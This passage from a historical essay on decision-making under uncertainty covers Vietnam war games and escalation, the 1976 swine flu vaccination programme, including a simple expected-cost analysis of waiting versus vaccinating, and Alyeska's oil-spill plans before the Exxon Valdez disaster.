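Early in 1964 Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed threatening to bomb North Vietnam's industry. He thought its leader, Ho Chi Minh, would rein in the Viet Cong because he "has an industrial complex to protect". An interagency group led by Robert Johnson, one of Rostow's own staff, examined the idea and reported in March that bombing would probably fail. They thought Hanoi cared more about controlling the whole of Vietnam than about its factories, and would escalate in response. They also advised the government to decide beforehand how far it would go and what it would do if the bombing did not work. That would have settled both questions before anyone had staked their reputation on the bombing. Ford says the report had no impact.

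The following month the Joint Chiefs of Staff tested much the same idea in a war game, SIGMA I-64. According to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the game ran from 6 to 9 April, with three teams of about 15 players and two rounds of moves. Umpires used their own judgement to decide what each move achieved. Most players were middle-ranking, from lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals, and they included intelligence officers.

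The American team bombed the North heavily. By the end, North Vietnam was badly damaged but still increasing its military pressure in the South. The Americans could expand the war and risk Chinese intervention, or back down and lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously said somebody had rigged the game. Two CIA officers who had taken part wrote to McCone that the players had made "facile assumptions" about bombing. They pointed out that the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from the South, so victory was not assured even if the North stopped helping them.

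A second war game in September, SIGMA II-64, involved much more senior people, including LeMay, McCone and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. The American side destroyed every target on its original list in North Vietnam, but the war continued. By the last day, the American side was planning landings in the North and air strikes on China.

Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, studied the whole series of war games, which ran from 1962 to 1967. McCone and Ball both recorded that the games had made them less confident in bombing, and Ball asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. LeMay, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, dismissed the games as useless and biased. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results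 got past McNamara to the president. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, reports that Robert Johnson thought the president had probably seen his group's findings.

LeMay's complaint had some merit, because the umpires decided whether bombing worked in the game and might have ruled differently if they had shared his faith in air power. Similar results from later games add only limited support, since the umpires and designers may have shared the same assumptions. The games were better evidence that the plan had no effective response to an enemy who refused to give in. Thomson recalled that in late 1964 some planners believed six weeks of air strikes would bring the North Vietnamese to ask for talks. When someone asked what would happen if they didn't, the reply was that another four weeks of bombing would do it. The real campaign began in early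 1965 and lasted more than three years.

Robert Johnson later acknowledged that his group could not suggest any other strategy that might have prevented a communist victory. He heard that senior officials had read the group's report and felt they had no alternative.

### What Johnson and McNamara believed

In his 1995 memoir, McNamara blamed the war largely on ignorance of Vietnam's history and nationalism. The Harvard historian Fredrik Logevall rejects this in *The architects of the Vietnam War knew it was doomed* (The Economist, 2026), arguing from internal records that American leaders were pessimistic from the start. In May 1964, Johnson told Bundy that he did not think Vietnam was "worth fighting for" but could see no way to leave. In February 1965, as the bombing campaign began, he told McNamara that he could not "see any way of winning". That June, with more troops on their way, McNamara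 admitted to a British official that nobody "at the centre of things" was talking about victory.

 

Francis Bator, Johnson's deputy national security adviser, warns in *No Good Choices* (2007) that the president often talked to persuade, tease or let off steam, so a despairing remark is not a considered estimate. Bator still thinks there is strong evidence that Johnson knew a decent outcome was unlikely.

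McNamara's doubts are better documented because his closest adviser on Vietnam, John McNaughton, kept a secret diary. Philip Taubman, who wrote a 2025 biography of McNamara with his brother William, describes it in Stanford University's *Examining Robert McNamara’s double life* (2025). In mid-1965 McNamara argued vehemently for sending more troops, but within months he concluded that the United States could not win militarily. In April 1966 he told McNaughton, "I want to give the order to get our troops out of there." He stayed in office for another 22 months, advising Johnson to limit the war and negotiate while carrying out orders to expand it. Publishers Weekly's *McNamara at War*, a review of the biography, adds that he kept using misleading statistics to tell the public that the war was going well.

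According to Taubman, McNamara neither resigned nor told Johnson to withdraw because he felt he owed the president loyalty, feared that his resignation would encourage North Vietnam, and still believed that a communist victory would spread communism across Southeast Asia. The effectiveness trap may also have played a part, but the reasons McNamara gave were mostly about duty and the consequences of defeat.

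In his memoir, McNamara remembered knowing less than he had at the time, although hindsight usually makes people exaggerate their earlier doubts. He may have found it easier to admit ignorance than to admit that he had sent men to fight a war he thought they could not win.

### Escalating to avoid defeat

Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argued in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that presidents seldom had illusions about the odds. On their account, Kennedy, Johnson and Richard Nixon escalated to avoid losing, and hoped that Hanoi would eventually tire and negotiate. *Misadventure Revisited* (Betts, 1983) restates the case with examples. In late 1965 McNamara privately estimated that the war might need 600,000 American troops by 1967, and admitted that even this would "not guarantee success". In 1967 Johnson sent 55,000 more men after the generals told him that the war would remain an indecisive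 "meat-grinder" without reinforcements, and could last three more years with another 95,000 men or two with 195,000.

Those choices make more sense if Johnson was trying to put off defeat while committing as little as he could than if he expected to win. Betts concludes that Johnson and Kennedy preferred an uncertain chance of victory to certain defeat, and that the results showed this was foolish. To justify acting on such poor odds, Johnson needed to believe that defeat would be extremely damaging or that the war would stay small. As the war grew, only the belief that defeat would be extremely damaging could still justify it.

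Some of the damage Johnson feared was political. In July 1965 Congress was still considering his bills on voting rights and on Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Bator argues that Johnson expected to lose much of this domestic legislation if he backed away in Vietnam. A leader in that position may put the country's interests at risk to protect his own political interests.

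The same fear explains why Johnson hid the escalation. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, had asked for an open-ended build-up, with 175,000 troops by Christmas. Bundy called the plan "rash to the point of folly". Johnson approved most of it but refused to call up the reserves, raise taxes or ask Congress for a new resolution. He announced the deployments at a midday press conference, understated the numbers and denied any change in policy.

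Bator, who says he was fond of Johnson, thinks the president should have been candid, even though this would have demoralised the South Vietnamese government and weakened America's bargaining position. The public might have accepted withdrawal more easily in 1967 or 1968 if Johnson had admitted from the start that the decision was close. The secrecy also damaged the decision itself. Johnson could not openly argue with Westmoreland about how to fight a war he would not admit he had started, so he left the ground strategy in the South to him.

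Gelb and Betts subtitled their book *The System Worked* because they thought the government had given presidents realistic estimates and done what the presidents asked. Thomson's account of the options Johnson received is much less favourable. In the summer of 1964, Johnson told his advisers to prepare the widest possible range of choices for after the election. They united behind bombing the North and presented it with two alternatives that Thomson calls phony, which were in effect blowing up the world or running away. The political scientist Richard Neustadt also criticised the White House staff for never seriously studying withdrawal. Betts replies that news of such a study would have leaked and undermined support for the war.

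Both accounts can be largely right. Johnson knew that escalation would probably not bring victory, but his staff had done far less to estimate the damage withdrawal would do. Some civilians also discounted the military's bleakest forecasts because they suspected the generals were exaggerating to get more troops and protect their reputations. So Johnson could believe that the odds were poor without accepting the worst estimates.

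The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *The Vietnam War in Retrospect* points out that the defeat of 1975 did not bring the consequences Johnson and McNamara had feared. This is only partial evidence that they were wrong in 1965, because by 1975 the United States had improved its relations with China, which Betts doubts it could have done a decade earlier.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Comparisons with earlier conflicts were one reason defeat looked so damaging. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argued that such comparisons help leaders define a situation, judge the stakes and find a possible response, then assess whether that response would succeed, whether it is right and how dangerous it would be. Officials in 1965 drew mainly on the Korean War, the Munich agreement and France's defeat by Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. These comparisons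 led to different answers, roughly as follows.

| Question | Korea, 1950–53 | Munich, 1938 | Dien Bien Phu, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | The North is attacking the South | An aggressor is testing its opponents | A Western army is fighting a nationalist movement |
| What is at stake? | The safety of other allies | A larger war later | Prestige, which a long failure would damage more |
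| Would force work? | Yes, South Korea survived | Probably, if used early | Probably not |
| Is it right? | Yes, to defend a victim | Yes, appeasement is wrong | Doubtful, if it looks colonial |
| What is the danger? | China may join the war | Waiting too long | A costly war without end |

Khong thought the Korean War was the most important analogy because it could explain both why Johnson intervened and why he kept the war limited. The Munich analogy could explain only the intervention. China had entered the Korean War after American forces advanced into the North, which was a reason to limit the force used in Vietnam.

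Ball attacked the comparison with Korea in his long critique of October 1964. North Korea had launched an open invasion, the United Nations had backed the defence of the South, and South Korea had a more stable government than South Vietnam. He thought France's war in Indochina was a better comparison. Bundy replied in a memo of June 1965 that France, unlike the United States, had been fighting for a colony and had been more divided at home. Bundy was right about these differences, but they did not show that American troops could defeat an enemy willing to outlast them.

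Thomson was more cynical about the comparisons. He wrote that policymakers had brought in Munich, Korea and Britain's war against communist guerrillas in Malaya to justify what they were doing. If so, officials would have used the comparisons mainly in public, and the comparisons would not have ruled out anything leaders wanted. But Khong found that officials used them in private too. Korea also gave Johnson a reason to refuse the invasion of North Vietnam that the Joint Chiefs wanted, and Bator confirms that Johnson was determined not to risk another Korea.

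But Johnson did not follow the Korean lesson when it was inconvenient. He often said that President Truman's great mistake in Korea had been failing to ask Congress for a declaration of war. Yet when Bundy pressed him in 1965 to hold a full Senate debate, Johnson told him to drop the subject. Johnson's telephone calls also suggest that the comparison with Korea did not convince him the war would go well. It probably influenced his view of the stakes and the dangers more than his view of the chances of success.

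### Do devil's advocates help?

Ball had a much better record than most of his colleagues, but his position as devil's advocate made his warnings easier to ignore. Ford, drawing on the journalist Stanley Karnow, writes that McNamara was shocked that Ball had put his October critique on paper. Ball recalled that Rusk and Bundy had dismissed the critique as an "idiosyncratic diversion" from the question of how to win.

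In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had small groups discuss a problem with one member who opposed the majority. Some of these dissenters argued sincerely, while others had openly been assigned the role. Sincere dissent led the rest of the group to produce more and better ideas, whereas assigned dissent tended to make people think of further arguments for the view they already held. Sincere dissenters did better even than role-players who agreed with the view they were assigned, as Ball more or less did.

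Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported a similar result in 2002. They asked about 200 managers and other employees to make an investment decision in groups, then let them choose further information to read. When group members already agreed, they mostly chose information that supported their preference. Genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

Appointing a devil's advocate still generally led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone, according to Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments. The experiments lasted hours, and the participants had no careers or reputations at stake, so the results are weak evidence about a government at war for years. But they do suggest that a leader should look for people who actually disagree and take their objections seriously.

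Even a sincere dissenter needs time and help to develop an alternative. During the missile crisis, Kennedy had assigned whole teams to develop alternatives. Ball based his critique of the war partly on Robert Johnson's report, which had reached him unofficially months after it was finished. Ball did not recommend outright withdrawal until 1965, after the first marines had landed in March.

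## The swine flu vaccination programme of 1976

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate all Americans against a new strain of influenza. Most of the experts who had recommended making the vaccine privately thought a pandemic was unlikely. No pandemic came, and in December officials stopped the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare form of paralysis.

The following year a new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, what he could learn from the affair. Neustadt was the critic of Lyndon Johnson's staff over Vietnam, and Fineberg was a doctor. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they reconstructed the decision from official files and interviews with the participants.

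### Odds that nobody discussed

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, caught respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the laboratory of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) reported that he and three other soldiers had swine flu.

Scientists believed that a related virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies against it. Leading experts also assumed that a pandemic always followed when the surface proteins of the circulating virus changed this much. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected influenza specialists, had just warned in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years and that another was due by 1979. He based this cycle on only two intervals, those between the pandemics of 1946,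 1957 and 1968.

By early March investigators had confirmed 13 cases of swine flu at Fort Dix, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. The investigators found no sign that it had spread beyond the camp.

On 10 March David Sencer, the CDC's director, presented this evidence to a committee of outside vaccine experts. The committee was independent in theory, but Sencer chaired it and largely chose its members. It had to act quickly because manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised eggs and had almost finished the next winter's supply. Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination programme at the CDC, recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the industry normally slaughtered its roosters at this point and could not then have resumed production for several months.

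Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others seem to have put the chance between 2 and 20%, but they did not argue about these figures at the meeting because they regarded them as personal judgments rather than science. Few expected the virus to be as deadly as in 1918, since doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed influenza. But nobody could prove it would be mild.

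The committee members gave Neustadt and Fineberg these figures more than a year later, so hindsight may have lowered them, although hindsight bias tends to be weaker for events that did not happen.

Russell Alexander, a public health specialist from the University of Washington, wanted to make the vaccine but wait for more evidence before injecting it. He thought doctors should be "conservative about putting foreign material into the human body", especially 200 million bodies. A New York Times reporter heard him ask at what point, in the preparations and in the progress of the disease, officials would stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. Alexander was so mild that other members later only vaguely remembered him mentioning stockpiling. Martin Goldfield, the New Jersey epidemiologist who had sent the first samples to the CDC, was eager to argue for the same pause, but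 Sencer did not invite him to.

Sencer's staff had dismissed stockpiling the day before. A vaccine takes two weeks to give protection, while an infected person falls ill within days, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country before clinics were ready. Either John Seal or Harry Meyer, both senior health officials, also made a less scientific argument, warning Sencer that people would say the government had done nothing if a pandemic killed Americans while the vaccine sat "in the refrigerator".

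The committee agreed that manufacturers should produce the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. The minutes did not record a decision on whether to carry out the plan.

### One deadline for two decisions

Sencer settled that question in a nine-page memo, which he finished on 13 March. It was addressed to the health secretary, David Mathews, but Sencer wrote it for the president to read. He set out four options:

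1. Do nothing.
2. Buy vaccine for people in federal health programmes, and encourage everyone else to get it from their own doctors.
3. Run a campaign through federal and state agencies only.
4. Run a campaign through those agencies and private doctors together.

According to Neustadt and Fineberg, Sencer framed the first three options so that they would be rejected. He recommended the fourth, immunising 213 million people in three months at a cost of $134 million. The options did not include Alexander's proposal to make the vaccine and hold it until there was another outbreak.

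Sencer described the choice as "go or no go", with about two weeks to decide. The deadline applied to securing eggs for making the vaccine, but not to the injections, which could not start before the summer. By proposing manufacture and vaccination together, Sencer made both look equally urgent.

Some people in the White House noticed that ordering the vaccine and choosing how to distribute it were separate decisions. James Cavanaugh, an aide to Ford, asked the health department about ordering first and choosing later. Somebody there told him that the virus would spread too fast. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking the Pentagon how to vaccinate the country in two to four weeks. If that was possible, waiting would have been much safer, but nobody followed up his idea. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, later recalled thinking "So why decide twice?", since the president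 already had plenty of decisions to make.

The experts' low estimates disappeared within days, much as Gray's three-in-ten estimate had disappeared behind "fair chance" in 1961.

| Date in 1976 | Source | Description of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most committee members, privately | 2–20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13 March | Sencer's memo | "Strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
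| 15 March | Health officials, to Mathews | Probability "unknown" |
| 15 March | Mathews, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans" |
| 24 March | Ford, to the public | "Very real possibility" of an epidemic |

Mathews may have exaggerated to impress the budget director. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that he had taken "unknown" to mean more than zero, and that this was enough. A politician could not tell voters after a disaster that he had saved the money because the chance was only 2 or 5%. So Mathews understood the odds might be low but thought he had to act anyway. Ford was the person most likely to be misled, as he received the request after Mathews had already decided.

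Refusing would also have been dangerous because the memo might leak. "That memo's a gun to our head," one participant remembered thinking. If it did leak and a pandemic followed, the public would learn that the president had rejected written advice from his own health officials. Sencer's colleagues doubted that he had intended this pressure and thought he had made the strongest case he could.

Memories of 1918 made the danger more vivid. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had heard terrible stories about that year's pandemic from his father, a doctor. Mathews bought copies of a new history of the pandemic for his colleagues and gave one to Ford. Sencer and Millar say that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 and that a member of Mathews's staff raised it with the White House. But the second "fact" in Sencer's memo was that the Fort Dix virus was related to the one blamed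 for 450,000 American deaths in 1918–19.

Several supporters also had professional reasons to welcome a large campaign. Kilbourne wanted to show the country the value of preventive medicine. Reuel Stallones, a committee member, hoped to "strike a blow for epidemiology", which he thought got less recognition than molecular biology. Cooper wanted voluntary groups and parents to support immunisation so that it would depend less on changing government budgets. These ambitions were respectable, but they justified a campaign equally well whether the chance of a pandemic was 2% or 20%.

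### A president asks for objections

Ford met his advisers on 22 March. Cooper declined to put a number on the risk, although he once offered "one to 99", which could mean a 1% chance or anything from 1% to 99%. Ford then asked to hear from scientists outside the government before he decided.

Two days later they gathered in the Cabinet Room. Cavanaugh had invited both Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines, thinking that if the plan had a weakness, Salk would find it. Salk spoke first and strongly supported mass vaccination, and Sabin agreed. Ford asked for a show of hands, and everyone raised theirs. He asked for objections, and there was a long silence. He then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who wanted to share doubts in private.

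One of the experts later regretted not telling Ford to delay the injections until there was clearly a real threat. Many of those present thought the meeting was staged. They had some reason to, since Sencer had telephoned Stallones the night before to tell him when to speak. Ford seems to have wanted honest advice, but he asked for it in front of a large audience, with the announcement almost ready. Alexander was not there, because Cavanaugh did not know of him and nobody else had put him on the list.

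Ford went straight to the press room with Salk and Sabin and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child". That evening CBS reported that some doctors and public health officials considered the programme premature but were afraid to say so publicly. Its sources included experts inside the CDC.

Insiders also doubted that the government could keep Ford's promise. The day after the announcement, Maurice Hilleman, who headed virus research at the drug company Merck, told officials that "you couldn't possibly have 200 million doses by fall". Cooper nevertheless told Congress that he wanted to reach at least 95% of the target population. Specialists at the CDC, who knew how many people had accepted earlier vaccines, had never imagined vaccinating more than 150 million. They attributed Cooper's higher figure to politics, but Congress took it as a scientific judgment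 because it came from him.

### From "unknown" to suspension

In April Alexander wrote to Sencer and recommended making the vaccine but not giving it unless there was another significant outbreak, in the United States or the Southern Hemisphere. He thought there was time to wait until September. Goldfield made a similar case on television. A senior epidemiologist told him he had some good points but that it was now time to "close ranks".

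By June there had been no further outbreak, and Sabin had changed his mind. He proposed training volunteers in every neighbourhood to vaccinate everyone within a day or two of a warning. Sencer replied with a short staff study which assumed that most immunisation programmes took two or three months, while a pandemic could spread across the country in less than two. Neustadt and Fineberg found some of the study's assumptions weak, such as the assumption that clinics would close one day a week during an emergency. One state health commissioner, who privately held back his own programme, claimed he could vaccinate his whole state in six weeks.

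The advisers sided with Sencer, partly because state officials said their preparations would lose momentum if he changed the plan. By then the advisers had learned that one dose did not work well in children. The stronger form of the vaccine gave many of them sore arms or fevers, and the milder form did not protect them. Officials understood that most children would have to go unvaccinated unless a pandemic began. In public, Sencer said only that more trials were needed.

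Insurers caused the next delay. In 1974 an appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award against the vaccine manufacturer Wyeth for failing to adequately warn the family of a baby who caught polio, even though Wyeth had packed a printed warning with the vaccine. The swine flu programme might produce huge numbers of claims, and insurers feared the cost of fighting even groundless ones. In late June they refused to cover the manufacturers, who then refused to bottle the vaccine. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people injured by vaccines, but someone in the Surgeon General's office had returned the proposal with the note "This is not a problem".

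The dispute gave Ford a chance to reconsider. On 19 July he asked Cooper whether their assumptions about the disease had changed since March. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability was still unknown. But most specialists felt that the odds were falling every week.

A numerical estimate of the chance of a pandemic, unlike "unknown", could have been lowered as months passed without an outbreak. Suppose an expert had put the chance at 10% in March, and thought that a coming pandemic had a three-in-four chance of causing a detectable outbreak by July. If none appeared, her estimate should have fallen to (0.10 × 0.25) ÷ (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90), or just under 3%.

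Structured estimates were possible. In early autumn, a researcher named Schoenbaum polled scientists on whether to continue the programme and concluded that the programme would give the best value if limited to people over 25.

Congress was reluctant to help drug companies and insurers until early August, when a mysterious illness killed several people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. The CDC ruled out influenza within days, but the scare had already revived the liability bill. Under the law, people who believed the vaccine had injured them would file claims against the government, which could try to recover the money from others. Ford signed it on 12 August, and vaccination began on 1 October.

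Ten days later, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after receiving the vaccine at the same clinic. Nine states suspended vaccination. Millar explained that about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 died each day, so a large campaign was bound to produce such coincidences. Neustadt and Fineberg thought he should have given the press this figure in advance. Officials had discussed the problem but worried that publicity would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

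In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that can be fatal. More cases followed there and in other states. The head of the CDC's monitoring system had expected some neurological complications, but nobody had planned what the government would do about a very rare one if there was no pandemic. On 16 December Sencer, Cooper and Ford agreed to suspend the programme.

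Manufacturers had produced about 156 million doses, and more than 40 million civilians had been vaccinated, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. By January 1977 the CDC estimated that vaccinated people were about eleven times as likely as others to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome. Their risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and their risk of dying from it was 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million people, that implies around 380 cases and 20 deaths. Only one further person, in Missouri, had caught swine flu without a direct link to pigs.

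### When waiting is the better choice

A calculation shows how much the experts' private odds mattered. Suppose the vaccine is ready, and let p be the chance of a pandemic. If officials vaccinate now and there is no pandemic, they incur a needless cost C, so the expected cost of vaccinating now is (1 − p)C. If they wait for a trigger and a pandemic comes, the delay does extra harm D, so the expected cost of waiting is pD. Waiting is better when pD is less than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is below C/(C + D).

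Suppose needless vaccination would do harm C, and delay in a pandemic would do ten times as much. Vaccinating immediately is then the better choice if the probability of a pandemic is above 1/11, or about 9%. At 2%, the expected harm is 0.98C from vaccinating immediately and only 0.2C from waiting. At 20%, it is 0.8C from vaccinating and 2C from waiting. The committee members who privately said 2% should therefore have wanted to wait, and those who said 20% should have wanted to go ahead. They needed to debate that disagreement, but they avoided doing so.

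The programme's total harm is uncertain, but deaths give a rough idea of it. If the vaccine killed 1 in 2 million recipients, vaccinating 213 million people would cause about 100 deaths. The table uses that figure for C and leaves out financial costs and non-fatal illness.

| Extra deaths if officials wait and a pandemic comes (D) | Threshold | Better choice at 2% | Better choice at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
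| 300 | 25% | Wait | Wait |
| 2,000 | About 5% | Wait | Vaccinate |
| 20,000 | About 0.5% | Vaccinate | Vaccinate |

This is more favourable to Sencer than the programme's reputation suggests. A loss of 20,000 lives is only 4% of the American toll in 1918, and preventing it would justify vaccinating everyone even at a 2% chance. Officials in March also had no evidence that the vaccine would kill anybody, so they would have used a smaller C and reached a lower threshold.

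But the same calculation counts against deciding in March to vaccinate. There was no vaccine to inject until the summer, so officials could have postponed that decision for several months without delaying any injections. With D at zero, the threshold is 100%, so waiting is better whatever the chance of a pandemic. Officials could have ordered the vaccine, helped the states to prepare and reviewed the evidence again in the summer. If the chance of a pandemic had fallen to 0.1% by October, waiting would have been right in every row of the table.

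The answer also depends on how quickly officials can act once they see a trigger. Sabin's volunteers or Rockefeller's soldiers would have reduced D and so raised the threshold. Poor surveillance would have lowered it, because a trigger is useless if nobody notices it in time. Answering Alexander's question therefore also meant deciding what the government should prepare. Before 1976, American officials mostly started planning for a pandemic only after somebody had found a new virus, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, so they had no agreed trigger to use.

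### Testing the comparison with 1918

Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later developed a way to examine historical comparisons. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they advise decision-makers to separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. Decision-makers should then do the same for the past case and list the likenesses and differences. They also recommend asking what new facts, by what date, would make people change their presumptions, which they named "Alexander's question".

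Applied to March 1976, the first step might have looked like this.

| | Fort Dix, 1976 | The pandemic of 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Soldiers had infected one another, and one had died | About 500,000 Americans died, including many young adults |
| Unclear | How severe the virus was, and whether it was still spreading | How many died from influenza itself and how many from bacterial pneumonia |
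| Presumed | A new strain always causes a pandemic, and one dose of vaccine would be safe and effective | A virus like the one at Fort Dix was responsible |

The 1976 outbreak resembled that of 1918 in some worrying ways. The viruses seemed to be related, and young adults again lacked immunity. The long quiet period after Fort Dix was not completely reassuring either because, as Sencer and Millar point out, influenza broke out at Fort Riley in April 1918 but did not become widespread until late summer.

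The differences from 1918 were just as important. By 1976, doctors had antibiotics and manufacturers could make a vaccine. Swine flu had been mild when it last circulated among people in the 1920s, and at Fort Dix it had disappeared within weeks while the ordinary winter strain continued to spread.

The comparison with 1918 was therefore a good reason to take an autumn pandemic seriously, but it could not show that one was likely. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were better guides to the practical problem. Most of the vaccine had arrived too late in both years, which was a reason to make it early in 1976. Those pandemics were less helpful in deciding whether to inject it, because their viruses had kept spreading and the 1976 virus had apparently stopped. A disease can also differ from the one planners expect, as it did when Britain faced Covid-19 with a plan written for influenza.

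### The defence, and the World Health Organization's advice

Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little. They put the programme's cost at $137 million, which they consider small beside the damage from a pandemic. They also point out that the monitoring system found a very rare side effect within weeks, and that the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed that risk if swine flu had been spreading.

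These are fair points about cost and benefit, but they depend on vaccination being the cautious option. Alexander objected that injecting 200 million healthy people was itself a risk, and that the government could prepare without taking that risk immediately. Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate". They also think the programme's status as a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop.

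Richard Krause, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases in 1976 and supported the programme, offers a different defence. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, Krause (2006) compares officials in an epidemic to generals who do not know where the enemy is or how strong it is. He thinks they may have acted too soon against swine flu, and that he may have acted too slowly against AIDS a few years later. The AIDS example is a useful warning against learning only from false alarms. Nobody in 1976 had researchers' later estimate that each person infected at Fort Dix passed the virus to only 1.1 or 1.2 others on average, which suggests that it would not have caused a major epidemic.

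The World Health Organization (WHO) gave much more cautious advice about the same outbreak. Its experts met in Geneva on 7 and 8 April and recommended, as the first option, that countries able to make the vaccine store it in bulk while watching for further cases. This was close to what Alexander wanted, and it turned out to be right.

The reasons for the advice were less impressive. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best*, used archives and interviews to show that most countries could not have copied the American programme. Britain's main manufacturer made about a million doses of influenza vaccine a year and might have managed three million in an emergency. At the start of the meeting, a senior WHO official reminded the experts that developing countries could not make any. Live vaccines were cheaper and easier to produce, but scientists feared they might mutate or combine with other strains.

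The experts then made the threat sound milder as they revised their report. They removed a direct reference to "person-to-person" spread from the press release and emphasised a British experiment in which six volunteers caught the virus and none became seriously ill. The experimenters had used a virus grown repeatedly in eggs, which tends to weaken it. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC's virus laboratory and helped write the report, thought the experiment proved little. But he agreed with the advice to wait, mainly because two months of surveillance had found no further spread.

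American officials had already demanded that the WHO publicly support Ford's plan, after one of its staff said in March that the organisation was surprised by it. "We had to beat the hell out of them," an American adviser said, and the WHO endorsed the plan the next day.

If a pandemic had started, most countries that followed the WHO's advice would probably have vaccinated too late, as they had in 1957 and 1968. Surveillance was weak in much of the world, and the WHO had not specified how many cases, or where, should trigger a campaign. Donald Henderson, who led the WHO's smallpox eradication programme and took part in the discussions with vaccine manufacturers, wrote to Neustadt in 1979 that the decision to wait might look "sound and rational" in retrospect, but that he knew it had been "borne of necessity".

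## Disaster plans and the Challenger launch in the 1980s

In 1976 American health officials knew how to make a vaccine and inject it, but other organisations have had to plan for disasters that nobody knew how to control, such as a huge oil spill in a remote sea or a nuclear war. In July 1989 the sociologist Lee Clarke visited Valdez, the Alaskan port where tankers load oil from the trans-Alaska pipeline. Four months earlier one of those tankers had caused what was then the largest spill in American history. In the public library Clarke found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He recalls in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (2010) that he later told a former oil worker in an Anchorage bar that the industry's plans "read like fantasy documents".

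The phrase became his term for a plan that cannot work but signals that an organisation is in control. He developed the idea in *Mission Improbable* (1999). A company that wants to run a pipeline or a reactor has to convince other people that it can handle the worst accident. If nobody has handled such an accident before, its planners choose a danger they do understand, treat the new one as a larger version of it, and borrow its procedures and success rates. Mauro Guillén (2001), a sociologist who reviewed the book, thought its key contribution was to show how organisations present an uncertain danger as an acceptable risk.

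### The Alaska oil plan

Alyeska, a company owned by seven oil firms, ran the pipeline and the terminal. Its 1987 plan for spills in Prince William Sound, which tankers cross to reach the ocean, had 248 pages, perhaps two-thirds of them maps and lists of equipment. In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, Clarke examined two imaginary spills that Alyeska had worked through in the plan.

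The smaller was a spill of 4,000 barrels. Alyeska's planners expected 400 barrels to evaporate, skimmers to collect 1,000 and chemicals to disperse another 1,000. The other 1,600 would reach the shore, where crews would recover 1,500, or 94%. That left 100 barrels unaccounted for. Even on these figures, much more than 100 barrels would have stayed in the environment, because dispersants only break oil into fine particles.

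The larger spill was 200,000 barrels, fifty times the size of the smaller one. The planners expected crews to recover half of the larger spill at sea and 15% from the shore, and only 5% to remain after evaporation and natural dispersal. In both scenarios they assumed that seas would be calm, visibility good and communications flawless, and that every organisation would know its job. They also assumed a lighter wind for the larger spill than for the smaller one.

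Cleanup of small spills in sheltered water could succeed. In January 1989 a tanker leaked about 1,700 barrels at the Valdez terminal, and Alyeska recovered roughly 95% of the oil within days. Clarke believes the planners took their assumptions from spills like this and applied them to the large one with little change.

Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a well-known reef.

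| | Alyeska's 200,000-barrel scenario | Exxon Valdez |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | 200,000 barrels, from a failed tank | About 260,000 barrels, nearly all within six hours |
| Conditions | Midsummer, light wind | A March night, then a storm on the third day |
| Booms and skimmers arrive | Within 5 hours | After more than 14 hours |
| Oil recovered | 65% | About 14% |

*Fate of the oil spilled from the Exxon Valdez* estimates that 14% of the oil was recovered, and the American ocean agency NOAA gives the same figure. This includes oil recovered during the later cleanup, for which Exxon paid $2.2 billion. In the first 72 hours, crews recovered fewer than 3,000 barrels, or about 1% of the spill.

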